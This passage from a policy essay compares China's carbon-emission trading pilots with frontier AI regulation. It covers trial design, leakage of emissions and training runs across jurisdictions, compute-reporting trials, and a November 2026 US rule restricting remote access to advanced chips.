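Delays also took up much of the decade. SHINE reported that the NDRC had once promised a national market for 2016. Heggelund, Stensdal and Duan acknowledge that bargaining between interest groups, the reorganisation of ministries and Covid-19 all held it up. The average experiment in Wang and Yang's data lasted only 2.25 years, and five of the pilots reached their first compliance deadlines less than three years after the notice. China's experience therefore doesn't show that a useful trial has to take ten years.

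Other researchers think the pilots themselves created problems. *The neoliberal policy experimentation on carbon emission trading in China* (Lo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews to argue that the markets and their rules were uncertain and fragmented. These weaknesses then helped justify more intervention by the central government.

Some fragmentation is unavoidable, since regions can't easily test different rules while sharing one market. Firms in the pilots also didn't know how long their allowances would remain valid, which was easier to prevent because the government could have told them at the start. An AI regulator could likewise announce at the start of a trial when it will end and what will happen to the duties it imposes.

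### American states as a comparison

California, New York and Illinois have passed different laws on frontier AI without the central direction that China's pilots had. No federal agency commissioned the laws, and there is no agreed date for comparing their results or plan for merging them. Wang and Yang contrast China's centrally directed trials with the more spontaneous experiments of federal countries.

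The state laws are also hard to compare because they cover many of the same companies. A factory in Shenzhen followed Shenzhen's rules and one in Wuhan followed Hubei's, but OpenAI will probably have to obey all three states' laws at once. If it handles safety incidents better in 2027, nobody will be able to tell which law was responsible. It may also adopt the strictest requirements everywhere to avoid running three systems.

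States can still learn practical lessons from one another. Illinois's audits, for example, should show what an audit costs and whether there are enough qualified auditors. Congress could make these lessons more useful by giving one agency the job of collecting the results, setting a common definition of training compute, and fixing a date to decide which rules to adopt nationally.

### A trial short enough for AI

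Frontier AI changes too quickly for a trial on the Chinese schedule. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase about 37-fold over the 2.25 years that an average Chinese experiment lasts. In three months it would grow by about half. A short trial would work best if it tested skills that stay useful when training methods change, such as matching a company's logs with its chips and electricity bills.

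Reporting is the easiest duty to test this way. A regulator could choose four developers and ask each how much compute it used for one recent training run. Two teams of auditors would estimate the figure separately, one from the chips and the other from the size of the model and its training data. If their estimates were within 30% of each other, the margin of error that the European Commission allows, the methods would probably be good enough for a reporting threshold. If one estimate were twice the other, the regulator would discover the problem before any fine depended on the estimates.

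In another trial, inspectors could record the number of chips at a few data centres, the electricity the chips used and the traffic between them, and try to tell when a large training run was under way. The operators would not reveal when runs had taken place until the end of the trial. This would test whether a regulator could detect an unreported run from outside.

Volunteers would make either trial look too successful. A developer that supports regulation might lend the auditors its best engineers, much as Chinese local governments spent extra money on their experiments. A regulator should therefore choose the participants itself and include at least one company that opposes the rule, although this would probably require a law.

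A short trial could show whether reporting is practical, but not whether it makes AI safer, because the worst accidents are too rare.

Testing compute allowances would be harder still. If a regulator capped only four developers, they would fall behind their competitors. If it capped every developer in one state, they could train their models in another.

### How emissions moved out of the pilots

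Economists call this problem leakage. Power stations and cement works don't seem especially prone to it. A power station needs fuel and a grid connection, and cement is heavy and cheap, so producers usually make it near limestone and their customers. Both kinds of plant take years to replace. But a company can shift production without moving a plant if it owns another elsewhere with spare capacity.

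*Carbon Leakage within Firm Ownership Networks* (2023) uses tax and ownership records to show that regulated companies in the pilots shifted production to unregulated firms with the same owners, and that emissions at those firms rose by 8.3%. If a regulated factory cut its emissions by 10,000 tonnes and its unregulated sister firms emitted 120,000 tonnes between them, an 8.3% rise at the sister firms would add 9,960 tonnes, cancelling almost the whole cut.

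After allowing for leakage, the study finds no statistically significant effect of the pilots on firms' total emissions. This is another reason to doubt that the pilots reduced China's emissions by as much as the large cuts Cui and colleagues found at regulated firms.

The leakage occurred mainly among firms with low emissions, in places where the regulatory risk was low, and where the pilot fixed a firm's total allowances. The last condition makes economic sense because moving production elsewhere saves a company much more under an absolute cap than under an intensity limit. In the earlier power station example, producing one MWh less saved the older plant 42.50 yuan under an absolute cap but only 2.50 yuan under an intensity limit.

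Research on leakage as a whole is less conclusive. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, reports evidence that the Chinese pilots led companies to invest elsewhere. It finds mixed evidence across carbon markets generally on whether companies move emissions between their own plants.

### Why a training run is easier to move

A developer can train a model in another country without moving its staff or customers, as long as it has a suitable data centre there and a fast connection. The model in the earlier example has 200 billion parameters, which take up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes each. At ten gigabits a second, the developer could copy the finished model back in a little over five minutes. Sending 15 trillion tokens of training text to the data centre, at roughly four bytes each, would take about 13 hours.

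A local cap on training compute could fail even if every data centre in the region obeyed it, because developers could train elsewhere. A reporting duty is less likely to drive them away, because it adds little work and doesn't stop them from training. A government can also apply the duty to the developer instead of the data centre, so that an American company has to report a training run in Malaysia just as it would one in Texas.

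### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has had to change the scope of its chip controls several times because companies could get computing power in different ways. Unlike a domestic safety law, these controls are meant to limit Chinese access to American technology, but they show how hard it is to regulate compute by location.

A ban on selling advanced chips to China does not stop a Chinese company from buying them for a data centre abroad. Since November 2023, US rules have therefore required a licence to supply such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are delivered elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that the Commerce Department restated this requirement in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the concern was Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia.

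Chinese companies could still rent chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

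The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. This again includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Data centres that already provided this much compute have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

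The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. If the chips in the earlier examples do 10^15 16-bit operations a second, each one counts for 16,000 units, so the limit is 750 chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 chips would perform about 9.5×10^24 operations in a year, slightly below the European threshold for a single model. They would need more than fifty years to complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP.

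A cloud company can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. It also covers changes of use after the chips are exported. But the regulator needs to know who the customers are and, in some cases, what they are doing. iNews24, a South Korean news site, notes an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media. A Chinese company could have a reason to describe a training cluster as a recommendation system.

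The rule also requires extra licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. This requirement still depends on location, so companies might build data centres in countries not on the list. The controls on Chinese customers, however, apply worldwide.

### What limits the movement of compute

Relocation is harder than the speed of a file transfer suggests. To finish a run of 5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 of the chips in the earlier examples. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 200 megawatts. Few places have that many advanced chips and that much electricity to spare, and a company building its own data centre would have to wait for both.

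The small number of chip suppliers also gives the United States influence abroad. Its rule applies to American chips even when another country's manufacturer builds them into a server. A foreign data centre that broke the rule could lose its supply of new chips. Chinese companies can buy chips made in China, but these may be slower or harder to obtain.

Scarcity does not prevent relocation altogether. Chinese companies found computing power in Southeast Asia while chips were in short supply. However, they had an unusually strong reason to look there, because they could not legally buy the best American chips at home. An American developer would be unlikely to go to the same trouble to avoid filing a report, though it might do so to escape a cap that delayed its next model.

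Host countries could help by keeping their own records. iNews24 reports that Malaysia is considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. Figures collected under such a law could help another government check what a developer reported about a run in Malaysia. But Malaysia benefits from investment in data centres, and a former deputy trade minister, Ong Kian Ming, expects the American rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region. A host government in that position may be reluctant to enforce another country's limits.
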